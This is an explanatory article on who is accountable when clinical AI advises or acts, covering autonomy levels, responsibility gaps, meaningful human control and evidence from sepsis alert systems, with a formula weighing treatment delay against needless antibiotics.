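# Human accountability for decisions made with AI advice in safety-critical settings

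## Advice, action and accountability: what the terms mean

Software in hospitals, aircraft and cars often detects a danger before the person in charge does. Some can only warn that person, and some can act without asking. In both cases, people want to know who must explain the outcome and who must pay for any harm. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers use overlapping terms to answer these questions.

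In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 2:10 a.m., a program that reads her chart raises an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. The only doctor on call is dealing with a cardiac arrest and doesn't open the alert until 3:25. The doctor reads the chart, agrees with the alert, and orders an antibiotic.

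If the patient does have sepsis, the seventy-five-minute wait did not help her, and a differently configured program could have placed the order itself at 2:10. But if it had, and she turned out to have no infection or to be allergic to the drug, somebody would have to answer for the mistake. That could be the doctor who never saw the order, the hospital that switched the program on or the company that built it. Nobody can sensibly decide whether the program should act on its own without some idea of how much harm the wait does and how much the doctor's review of the chart helps. The same questions come up in cockpits and cars, where the wait lasts seconds.

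### Five levels of clinical autonomy

"Warning" and "acting" are coarse categories, because software can do much of the work of a decision without making it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels, numbered A0 to A4. Here is the antibiotic order at each level.

| Level | What happens at 2:10 |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The program puts the patient's temperature, pulse and blood results on one screen. The doctor has to think of sepsis herself. |
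| A1, advisory decision support | The program warns of probable sepsis and recommends an antibiotic. The doctor writes the order, or doesn't. |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | The program fills in the order, with drug and dose. The order goes nowhere until the doctor approves it for this patient. |
| A3, bounded delegated action | The program sends the order to the pharmacy, within limits the hospital set beforehand (say, one drug, first dose only, no recorded allergy). Nobody approves this patient's order. |
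| A4, adaptive autonomous management | The program starts the antibiotic, follows the patient's response over several days, and changes or stops the treatment as it goes. |

Liu and Liu draw two boundaries on this scale. One of them, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2. At A1 the doctor has to compose the order, and so has to think about it at least a little. At A2 the order is already written and one click releases it, so a tired doctor can approve a drug without considering it. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

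The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, and crossing it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If a doctor is busy elsewhere, the patient goes untreated at A2 but gets the drug at A3, because the order stands unless the doctor cancels it.

A level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The program on this ward might order a blood test at A3 but antibiotics at A2. An order can be at A3 even if a person carries it out. A nurse hangs the antibiotic bag at either level, but at A3 nobody has asked the nurse, or anyone else, whether this patient should have it.

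To limit delegation, Liu and Liu want hospitals to keep an "automation scope of practice", which records what the software may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that supports each permission with evidence from the place where the software runs. If the conditions are not met, the hospital withholds the action, moves it down a level or suspends it. Liu and Liu do not assume that systems should progress to A4, and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. The scheme is still a proposal, and they ask for independent tests of whether different reviewers would assign the same system to the same level.

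There are also competing schemes. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts from a level at which the dentist reads the X-ray unaided. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law with three classes of clinical AI on November 24, 2026, the day Liu and Liu's paper appeared. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol, and an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review". The draft's line between assistive and directive falls where Liu and Liu put the delegation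 boundary. The draft seems to have no line at their other boundary, since a bare suggestion and a ready-made order would both count as assistive.

Product labels are a poor guide to whether an AI system advises or acts. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and other people who work with healthcare AI in the United States, conducted in late 2025. The interviewees could not agree on what "agentic" AI means. Companies sell it as software that plans and acts independently, but in practice the systems ran under near-total human oversight.

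### What waiting costs and what checking is worth

*Delay cost* is the extra harm that occurs while a system waits for a human to respond. A *false alarm* is a warning given when the danger is absent. At A1 and A2 a false alarm mostly wastes a doctor's time, but at A3 it leads to treatment the patient did not need.

A little arithmetic shows how the two trade off. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are right, *D* the average harm that the wait does to a patient who really has sepsis, and *W* the average harm of giving the drug to a patient who doesn't. Let *c* be the share of false alarms that the doctor would catch. Acting at once then does less harm than waiting when

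*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *W*

If one alert in five is right and the doctor catches half of the false ones, immediate action is better only if waiting does more than twice as much harm as a needless dose. This calculation leaves out the true alerts that a doctor wrongly dismisses, which would strengthen the case for acting immediately.

People tend to take the term *c* for granted. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, pushes *c* towards zero. A hospital in that position incurs the full delay and gets almost no checking in return. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of how such teams fail, also describes the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many redundant warnings that they stop responding to the important ones. Explanations of the machine's reasoning do not reliably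 help. According to the review, a detailed explanation can overload a clinician who is already stretched and so encourage the shortcut it was meant to prevent.

The order of work may also matter. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the tool's output, from a concurrent one, in which the output is available from the start. The sequential workflow lets the clinician first form an opinion to compare with the tool's output, but it takes longer.

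Averages also don't show whether anyone can undo a mistake. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a machine's permission to act should depend not only on its competence but also on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and on whether its consequences stay bounded. They are writing about robots and other machines that move patients, but the test also applies to the antibiotic. A pharmacist can cancel a wrong order at 2:15, but nobody can take back the dose once it has reached an allergic patient's bloodstream.

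### Accountability, liability, moral responsibility and blame

Suppose the hospital does run the order at A3, and the patient is allergic to the drug. Another hospital recorded the allergy years ago, but the program stopped reading outside records after its latest update. A product manager at the developer knew about the fault and released the update anyway. The program orders the drug, the nurse hangs the bag, and the patient nearly dies.

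Her family is furious with the nurse, the only person they saw do anything. Their reaction is *blame*, which people can feel whether or not its target deserves it. Madeleine Elish calls someone in the nurse's position, who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, a "moral crumple zone". The hospital's chief medical officer has to explain to the family and the regulator why a program was ordering drugs unsupervised, and may lose her job over it. This is *accountability*, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The hospital pays compensation in a settlement, which is *liability*, the legal duty to compensate for harm. *Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of blame or praise, and most of it belongs to the product manager, whom the family has never heard of.

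*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on medical AI use "accountability" to mean liability, responsibility or transparency, and that some engineers measure it as the reliability or replicability of a model. A hospital could meet the engineers' definition and still have nobody to answer to the family. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) separates three aspects of responsibility: authorship of an act together with liability for it, a duty of care for some task, and the obligation to justify one's conduct with reasons. Buddeberg observes that the debate about AI concentrates on authorship and, to some extent, on justification. Duty of care gets less attention, though it is the aspect that applies before anything has gone wrong. In the example, duty of care would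 have meant somebody checking, after each update, that the program still read allergies recorded elsewhere.

Moral responsibility has stricter conditions than the other notions. Andreas Matthias sets them out in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are responsible for an act only if they know the particular facts surrounding it (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts (the control condition). These conditions settle most cases involving ordinary machines. If someone burns down the house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because a candle's user can't expect and manage an explosion. Sometimes no one meets the conditions. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. When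 the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss.

At A1, the doctor on call passes both tests because she reads the chart and can order the drug or refuse it. At A2, she can still refuse, but she has thirty prepared orders in her queue and no time to open every chart, so she knows very little about what she is approving. At A3, she has neither knowledge nor control of this order.

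Legal liability does not always require these conditions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. So a court can properly order a hospital to pay damages when no one there did anything wrong. Liability becomes a problem when it is assigned to a person on the basis of control they no longer have. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI that prescribes by itself, warns that liability may fall on clinicians who can no longer control the outcome.

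### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* occurs when harm is caused through a machine and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for that harm. Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would lead to a growing number of these gaps.

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules as it goes, so neither its programmer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
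3. Adding a human supervisor often fails to restore control, because the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or works too fast to follow, or because supervision would cost too much.
4. Therefore some machines cause harms for which nobody can justly be responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias gives the example of a neural network that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely, but as a result more healthy people receive a frightening diagnosis. Matthias argues that having an expert confirm each result is not a solution, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert and would be unnecessary if one were always available.

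That answer works well for the remote clinic but less well for the surgical ward, where there is a doctor who is only late. The claim about prediction is most convincing for software that keeps learning after installation. If a developer freezes a sepsis model before release, the model will not change in use, but testing is still the main way to find out what it will do, as Matthias says of trained neural networks generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

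Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion by elimination. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. Its programmers built it to make its own choices, so this choice was not theirs. The officer who sent it did not choose the victims, and punishing the officer anyway would hold someone "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). That leaves the machine, which nobody can punish. Sparrow adds a premise that Matthias does not use, that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons. Matthias instead expects society to keep its learning machines and calls for new moral and legal practice to deal with them.

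The obvious reply to both is that people chose to put the system into use. The hospital's managers chose A3, and the developer chose to sell a product that allowed it. None of them could foresee this patient's order, but they could foresee that some orders would be wrong, and with decent testing they could have estimated how many. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against error in the individual case. That seems too quick. A board that knows its program will wrongly treat one patient in two hundred, and accepts that rate, has made an informed decision. Matthias partly concedes the point in other footnotes in the same paper, acknowledging that a manufacturer who failed to advertise a machine's dangers might be responsible for selling it.

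Gong (2025) turns the reply into a rule. Where no one seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go mainly to those who voluntarily took the earlier step that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit personally from it. Gong holds that, in theory, every such case involves at least one person who meets both conditions. The rule fits a manager who delegated orders to save on night staff and earn a bonus. It fits less well for a ward chief who delegated them only because patients were dying while they waited, and gained nothing. Allocating responsibility to someone under this rule is also not quite the same as showing that they were at fault.

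Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a special problem. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports the suspicion that the supposed gaps are just accidents, and Matthias's own example of the Mars technician shows that people already live with harms that are nobody's fault. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but thinks the gaps need not trouble anyone. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) rejects this view as incoherent, arguing that to call something a responsibility gap is already to say that it matters.

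Much of the disagreement eases once the four notions are distinguished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) themselves divide the responsibility gap into separate gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A hospital can take on accountability and liability in advance, by contract or by statute, without controlling the individual order. But it cannot make someone culpable when everyone was careful. For medical software, the fact that somebody chose to deploy it therefore largely settles who must explain and pay, but not whom to blame for a single wrong order that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. Matthias has since shifted his attention to the powerful, telling The Irish Times in a 2023 interview that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

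### Meaningful human control

If gaps come from lost control, one remedy is to keep control, usually by requiring a human "in the loop". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective, especially when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human ability. People debating autonomous weapons therefore began to demand *meaningful* human control, without agreeing on what "meaningful" required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered a definition with two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

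*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and would change if those were different. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this test. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, and it was right only until someone showed it a husky in snow. A sepsis program could fail in the same way if it had learned to raise an alert whenever a doctor had already ordered tests for infection. It would look accurate, but it would be responding to the doctors' suspicions rather than the patient's illness. For the antibiotic order, tracking means that the program would not have ordered the drug if the patient had no infection, and would have chosen a different one if she were allergic.

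*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for them. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be too drunk to control anything at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a doctor who is asleep when the program orders a drug may still be responsible if she approved its use without finding out what it could do. If she made reasonable checks and the developer had concealed a fault, responsibility passes to the developer.

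One person must satisfy both halves of tracing, and organisations are likely to fail at this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that they will answer for the weapon but overestimate what it can do. The hospital would have the same problem in a slightly different version of the allergy case. In that version, the product manager knows about the missing records but believes that a doctor approves every order, as at A2, while the chief medical officer knows that the hospital is running the program at A3 but believes that it reads all allergies. The product manager understands the program and the chief medical officer expects to answer for it, but neither does both, and the patient gets the drug.

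On this account, a doctor's click is not enough for meaningful control, and it is not always necessary. A doctor who clicks to approve thirty cases without reading them does not have meaningful control. A program at A3 might remain under meaningful control without a click if it tracks the right things and someone who understands it has accepted responsibility for it. Control also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control in this sense, and is culpable because of that control.

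Hospitals still have to make hard choices when they apply this definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone has to decide how reliably a system must respond to reasons before it counts as tracking them, and whose reasons it should track. On the surgical ward, these could be the patient's wish to avoid a needless drug, the doctor's wish to treat early, or the hospital's wish to use fewer antibiotics. Regulators have not provided much detail either. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as systems become more autonomous, or what level of review remains meaningful.

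## Sepsis alerts: what waiting for a clinician costs

Hospitals have used sepsis alerts long enough for researchers to study what happens between an alert and treatment. In *septic shock*, the most dangerous form of sepsis, blood pressure falls so far that doctors need drugs called vasopressors to raise it. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* reports 48.9 million sepsis cases and about 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017.

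Treatment begins with a set of steps called a bundle. Staff take blood cultures to identify the microbe responsible, measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), and give broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria. Killing the bacteria early may spare organs that have not failed yet, so doctors try to start within hours. It is hard to know whom to treat because fever, a racing pulse and confusion after an operation can come from an infection, but also from pain, blood loss or the operation itself.

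### From patient record to treatment at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning program that searches electronic patient records for signs of sepsis. Five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C., installed it.

1. The program reads the record as it fills up, including vital signs, laboratory results, medicines, past procedures and notes. It turns these into a risk score, using patterns it learned from five years of old records, and allows for other illnesses that can look like sepsis.
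2. When the score is high enough, an icon appears beside the patient's name in the clinician's list. TREWS doesn't page anyone or open a pop-up window, because its designers wanted to avoid interrupting people and tiring them out with alerts.
3. A clinician who clicks the icon sees the measurements behind the alert, with stars next to the most influential ones. The clinician then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until there is more information. A nurse can assess the patient first and pass the alert on.
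4. The clinician orders treatment through the same page. A nurse can see that part of the page but can't place the orders.

Nothing reaches the pharmacy until a person orders it, so TREWS stays on the advisory side of what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary.

The software itself also adds a delay. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one of the hospitals. The version there withheld each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because doctors wanted something they could verify at the bedside. The designers accepted less advance warning so that people would believe the alerts. The doctors still saw themselves as ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and several worried that regulators might one day use such systems to impose treatment on patients whose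 doctors disagreed with the alert.

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every fifteen encounters. Henry and colleagues report that it flagged 82% of the patients who had sepsis. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within one hour, 73% within three hours, and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

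This is a high response rate for hospital software, as users of most such systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts. Still, more than a quarter of the alerts had no recorded evaluation after three hours. Some of those patients may have been receiving proper care anyway, because a doctor could see the icon and start treatment without filling in the form.

### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

Adams and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports a difference of 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for other differences between the patients (95% confidence interval 1.7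 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) presents this as evidence that an alert can improve outcomes when staff respond to it properly. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) describes it more carefully as an adjusted association. Kshatri is right, because nobody randomised which alerts were confirmed promptly. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for the patients who were easiest to help.

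The Johns Hopkins records give some reason to suspect this. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient who really had sepsis if the usual symptoms were missing or the patient was severely ill in general. They also dismissed more of these alerts in the evening and at night. Confusing cases at night were therefore more likely to end up in the comparison group, and those patients might do worse however the clinician responds to the alert. Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences, and much of what makes a case confusing is never recorded.

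The 3.3 points also shouldn't be read as the effect of delay alone, because the comparison group includes alerts that a doctor opened promptly and rejected, as well as alerts that nobody opened in time. Rejecting an alert is an error of judgement that a faster doctor could also make. The research was also done by people with a financial interest in the system, since Johns Hopkins and some of the developers earn money from a licence to Bayesian Health, which one of the developers founded. This is a reason to want a randomised trial, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

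### What the randomised trials tested

Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts compare having an alert with not having one, so they do not show whether the software should wait for the doctor.

In an emergency department in Thailand, researchers randomised clusters of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60% without it (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*).

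An American emergency department tried sending the alert to more than one person. It randomised 598 patients with sepsis to standard care or to a flag in the record plus an automatic message to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The design can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist. Neither this trial nor the Thai one is among the four studies in the review that reported fewer deaths.

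The Saudi SCREEN trial did find fewer deaths, and with much simpler software. Its alert used qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. Critical Care Reviews describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. The alerts first ran invisibly on the wards of five hospitals, and the researchers then made them visible to one group of wards after another, in random order, until every ward had them. Because the alerts ran even where staff couldn't see them, the researchers could compare similar patients with and without a visible warning. But visible alerts become more common over time in this design, so the analysis has to separate their effect from any general improvement in care.

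HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that patients on wards with visible alerts were less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Staff on those wards were also more likely to test a flagged patient's lactate and order intravenous fluids. SCREEN, whose software only issued warnings, is better evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can save lives.

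Pooled analyses point the same way but rest mostly on weaker studies. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies and estimated that automated alerts cut the risk of death by 29%, but only six were randomised. Delays are also hard to compare across hospitals. In another pooled analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, most of the studies used for treatment times measured from admission or triage, and only one measured from the alert.

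### The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that followed the doctors

The previous section described a hypothetical sepsis program that had learned to react to doctors' suspicions instead of the patient's illness. The Epic Sepsis Model, which came with a widely used hospital records system, seems to have been similar. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, its reported accuracy in identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall. Accuracy fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, not much better than a coin toss.

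*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in an outside validation on 38,455 hospitalisations, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its positive results were correct. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that providers using other programs were switching off alerts without acknowledging them because so many were false.

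If the doctor has already ordered a blood culture, a sepsis alert saves no time even when it is correct, and a program that prescribed antibiotics in response would gain very little. Epic has since revised the model, so the old figures don't show how well the current version works.

### How much an hour matters

The best-known estimate of how treatment delay affects sepsis deaths comes from New York, which in 2013 began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols and report their cases. *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) covered 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death.

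The effect is easier to understand as a change in the death rate. In this group 22.8% of the patients died, which gives odds of 0.228 ÷ 0.772, or 0.295. Multiplying by 1.04 gives 0.307, which corresponds to a death rate of 23.5%, so an hour's delay adds about 0.7 percentage points. The published curves for the whole bundle give a similar figure. Finishing at six hours was associated with mortality about 3 points higher than finishing within the first hour, or 0.6 points an hour.

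That figure also allows a rough check on TREWS. Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner. At 0.7 points an hour, that would explain about 1.3 of the 3.3 points. The rest would have to come from something else, such as closer attention from staff or differences between the patients.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 0.7 figure. The New York study was not randomised either. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could account for the bundle result if it was twice as common among patients treated an hour later and multiplied the odds of death by more than 1.35. An unusual presentation is a plausible example, since it might both slow the doctor down and make the patient harder to save. An earlier meta-analysis of 11 observational studies had found no significant benefit from giving antibiotics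 within three hours.

The effect also varied between patients. Each hour's delay in completing the bundle multiplied the odds of death by 1.05 among patients on vasopressors and by 1.02 among the rest, for whom the confidence interval reached 1.00. Delay was measured from when staff began the sepsis protocol, so somebody already suspected sepsis, and applying the result to a ward patient whom no doctor has yet considered is an extrapolation.

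In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) used two models to sort 34,087 emergency patients by how likely they were to have sepsis and to go into shock. They excluded patients already in shock. Patients with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock died at similar rates whether they received antibiotics within an hour, within three hours or later. Among patients with probable sepsis at the main study site, mortality was lower for those who received antibiotics within an hour of triage.

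Doctors were already treating the sickest patients first. The median time to antibiotics was 1.7 hours in the highest-risk group, where 23.2% died or went into hospice care, and 4.6 hours in the lowest-risk group, where 1.9% did. Long delays therefore occurred mostly among the patients they were least likely to harm, so multiplying an average delay by an average hourly risk will tend to overstate the harm.

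An hour's delay also adds less risk for patients who are less likely to die. If the 1.04 odds ratio held for someone with a 5% chance of dying, an hour would add about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.7. According to *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support a one-hour antibiotic rule because its task force feared that an hour was too short for a proper investigation and that patients would get antibiotics they didn't need.

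### Waiting or treating automatically

The previous section compared the two policies with a simple inequality, and sepsis research allows a fuller version. In this section, *c* stands for the harm of a needless treatment rather than the share of false alarms a doctor catches. Harm is measured in percentage points of death risk.

- *p* is the chance that an alert is true.
- *h* is the added risk of death per hour of delay, and *d* is the number of hours that automatic treatment would save.
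- *m* is the share of true cases that the clinician dismisses, and *L* is the harm of a dismissal.
- *s* is the share of false alarms that the clinician stops.

Suppose the software waits. If the alert is true, the clinician either confirms it and the patient suffers the delay, or dismisses it and the patient suffers *L*. If the alert is false, the clinician may still treat the patient needlessly. The average harm per alert is

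*p*[(1 − *m*)*hd* + *mL*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*c*

If the software treats everyone at once, the patients with sepsis lose no time and every false alarm leads to a needless treatment. The average harm is (1 − *p*)*c*. Subtracting the needless treatments that occur under both policies shows that automatic treatment does less harm when

*p*[(1 − *m*)*hd* + *mL*] > (1 − *p*)*sc*

This example uses *p* = 0.38 from the TREWS evaluations, *h* = 0.7 from New York and a saving of one hour. It assumes a perfect clinician who dismisses no true cases (*m* = 0) and stops every false alarm (*s* = 1). The left side is then 0.38 × 0.7 = 0.266 and the right side is 0.62*c*, so the two are equal when *c* is about 0.43 points. Automatic treatment is better if needless doses do less harm than one death per 230 patients who receive them.

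Clinicians make mistakes, which strengthens the case for acting on the alert without waiting for one. The table shows the break-even value of *c* for different clinicians, with *L* set at 3 points. That is roughly the difference Seymour and colleagues found between finishing the bundle at six hours and finishing it in the first hour.

| Share of true cases dismissed (*m*) | All false alarms stopped (*s* = 1) | Half stopped (*s* = 0.5) | A fifth stopped (*s* = 0.2) |
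|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 2.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 2.85 |
| 0.29 | 0.84 | 1.68 | 4.19 |

If staff approve nearly everything, as overseers of automated systems sometimes do, automatic treatment wins even when a needless dose is quite harmful.

The value of 0.38 for *p* also needs scrutiny. It is the share of alerts that clinicians confirmed, so using it treats their verdict as the truth. This implicitly assumes *m* = 0 and *s* = 1, since a clinician whose verdict defines sepsis can't be wrong about it.

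The Johns Hopkins records support a different estimate, because researchers later applied fixed criteria to decide who had really had sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 28,243 alerts. By the later criteria, about 7,600 of those patients had sepsis, so *p* is 0.27. Clinicians had confirmed 5,388 of them, or 71%, so *m* is 0.29. Clinicians confirmed 10,644 alerts in total, which means about 5,250 were for patients who did not meet the criteria. That is a quarter of the false alarms, so *s* is 0.75. With these values, the break-even *c* is 0.67 points. This figure is rough, because the criteria are also imperfect and a clinician who clicks "sepsis" hasn't necessarily given a drug. Still, it suggests that assuming a perfect clinician in the first calculation made waiting look somewhat better than it was.

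Changing *h* can easily reverse the conclusion. Halving both *h* and *L* halves the break-even, to 0.34 points. For patients like those in Gross and colleagues' lowest-risk group, for whom delay made no detectable difference, *h* may be close to zero, in which case even a fairly harmless antibiotic is not worth giving automatically. In their highest-risk group, 74% of patients had sepsis. With *h* at 0.7 and a perfect clinician, the break-even for that group is about 1.95 points. For an alert that is right only 12% of the time, like the old Epic model, the break-even is about 0.10 points.

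The hours saved matter just as much. The original break-even of 0.43 falls to 0.11 if a doctor would have answered within fifteen minutes and rises to 1.29 if nobody would have answered for three hours. For the woman on the surgical ward, whose doctor took seventy-five minutes, the break-even is 0.54. Automatic brakes in cars pose the same problem, with the delay in seconds.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of *c*. The developers of TREWS said that they had no measure of over-prescription and left the question to later work. A single dose for a patient with no recorded allergy probably does less than 0.43 points of harm, while a week of several strong antibiotics might do more. The case for automatic treatment is therefore strongest for a first dose, in a patient at high risk of shock, when no doctor is likely to come soon. Treating every alert automatically would depend on an estimate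 of *h* that may not apply to most of the patients.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes harm only to the patient being assessed. Each needless course of antibiotics also helps resistant bacteria spread, which may harm people in another hospital years later. A hospital that switched on automatic treatment would increase *c* for these people, but its calculation would not include them.

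It also leaves out consent. A doctor at the bedside can explain that the diagnosis is uncertain and ask whether the patient wants the drug. Some patients are too ill to answer, but the woman on the ward might be awake. If the order goes out at 2:10 and the nurse hangs the bag at 2:20, someone would still have to ask her. The hospital could make that the nurse's job, but then the nurse would need to know why the program ordered the drug and have the authority to withhold it.

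A false alarm may still mean that something is wrong. A patient with a racing pulse and low blood pressure who doesn't have sepsis could be bleeding internally. A doctor who comes to check the alert may find the bleed, but an antibiotic given automatically would do nothing for it and might reassure the staff. The formula counts the benefit of withholding the drug but leaves out the benefit of finding the real problem.

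The case for speed also depends on the treatment. Seymour and colleagues found no significant association between mortality and the time taken to complete the first large dose of fluid. They also note that giving a lot of fluid quickly can harm some patients, for instance by filling their lungs. They warn against concluding that early fluids are useless, because sicker patients tend to get fluids sooner. Still, their data give a hospital much less reason to automate fluids than antibiotics.

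Blood tests are a better candidate. The software could order a lactate measurement and blood cultures as soon as it raises an alert, which would require only a needle stick and some laboratory time. Staff need to take the cultures before the first antibiotic anyway, and the lactate result would be ready when the doctor arrived. Suppose an abnormal result raised the chance of sepsis from 0.38 to 0.60. The break-even *c* would then rise from 0.43 to 1.05, and the case for an immediate antibiotic would be much stronger. Delaying the drug by half an hour to get that result would harm a patient with sepsis by about 0.35 points, so the delay is justified only if the test changes enough decisions.

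### When nobody answers the alert

A hospital can also send the alert to a second clinician instead of waiting for the first or treating automatically. This shortens the delay, *d*, and still lets a clinician check for false alarms. If a second clinician could have seen the woman on the ward after thirty minutes instead of seventy-five, the break-even would fall from 0.54 to 0.21 points, and automatic treatment would be much harder to justify.

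TREWS shows why a hospital might need such a rule. Its icon appears silently in a list, and whoever is looking after the patient is supposed to notice it. This causes little annoyance on a busy night, but the icon is easy to miss. At the five hospitals, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many others in the previous day.

At the University of California, San Diego, alerts from a sepsis program called COMPOSER go first to nurses, who decide whether to involve a doctor. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, the designers chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and never open the chart with the alert. Nurses referred about 55% of the alerts to a doctor, and those patients were more likely to get timely antibiotics. Sepsis mortality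 fell by 17% in relative terms after the hospital introduced the program, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed.

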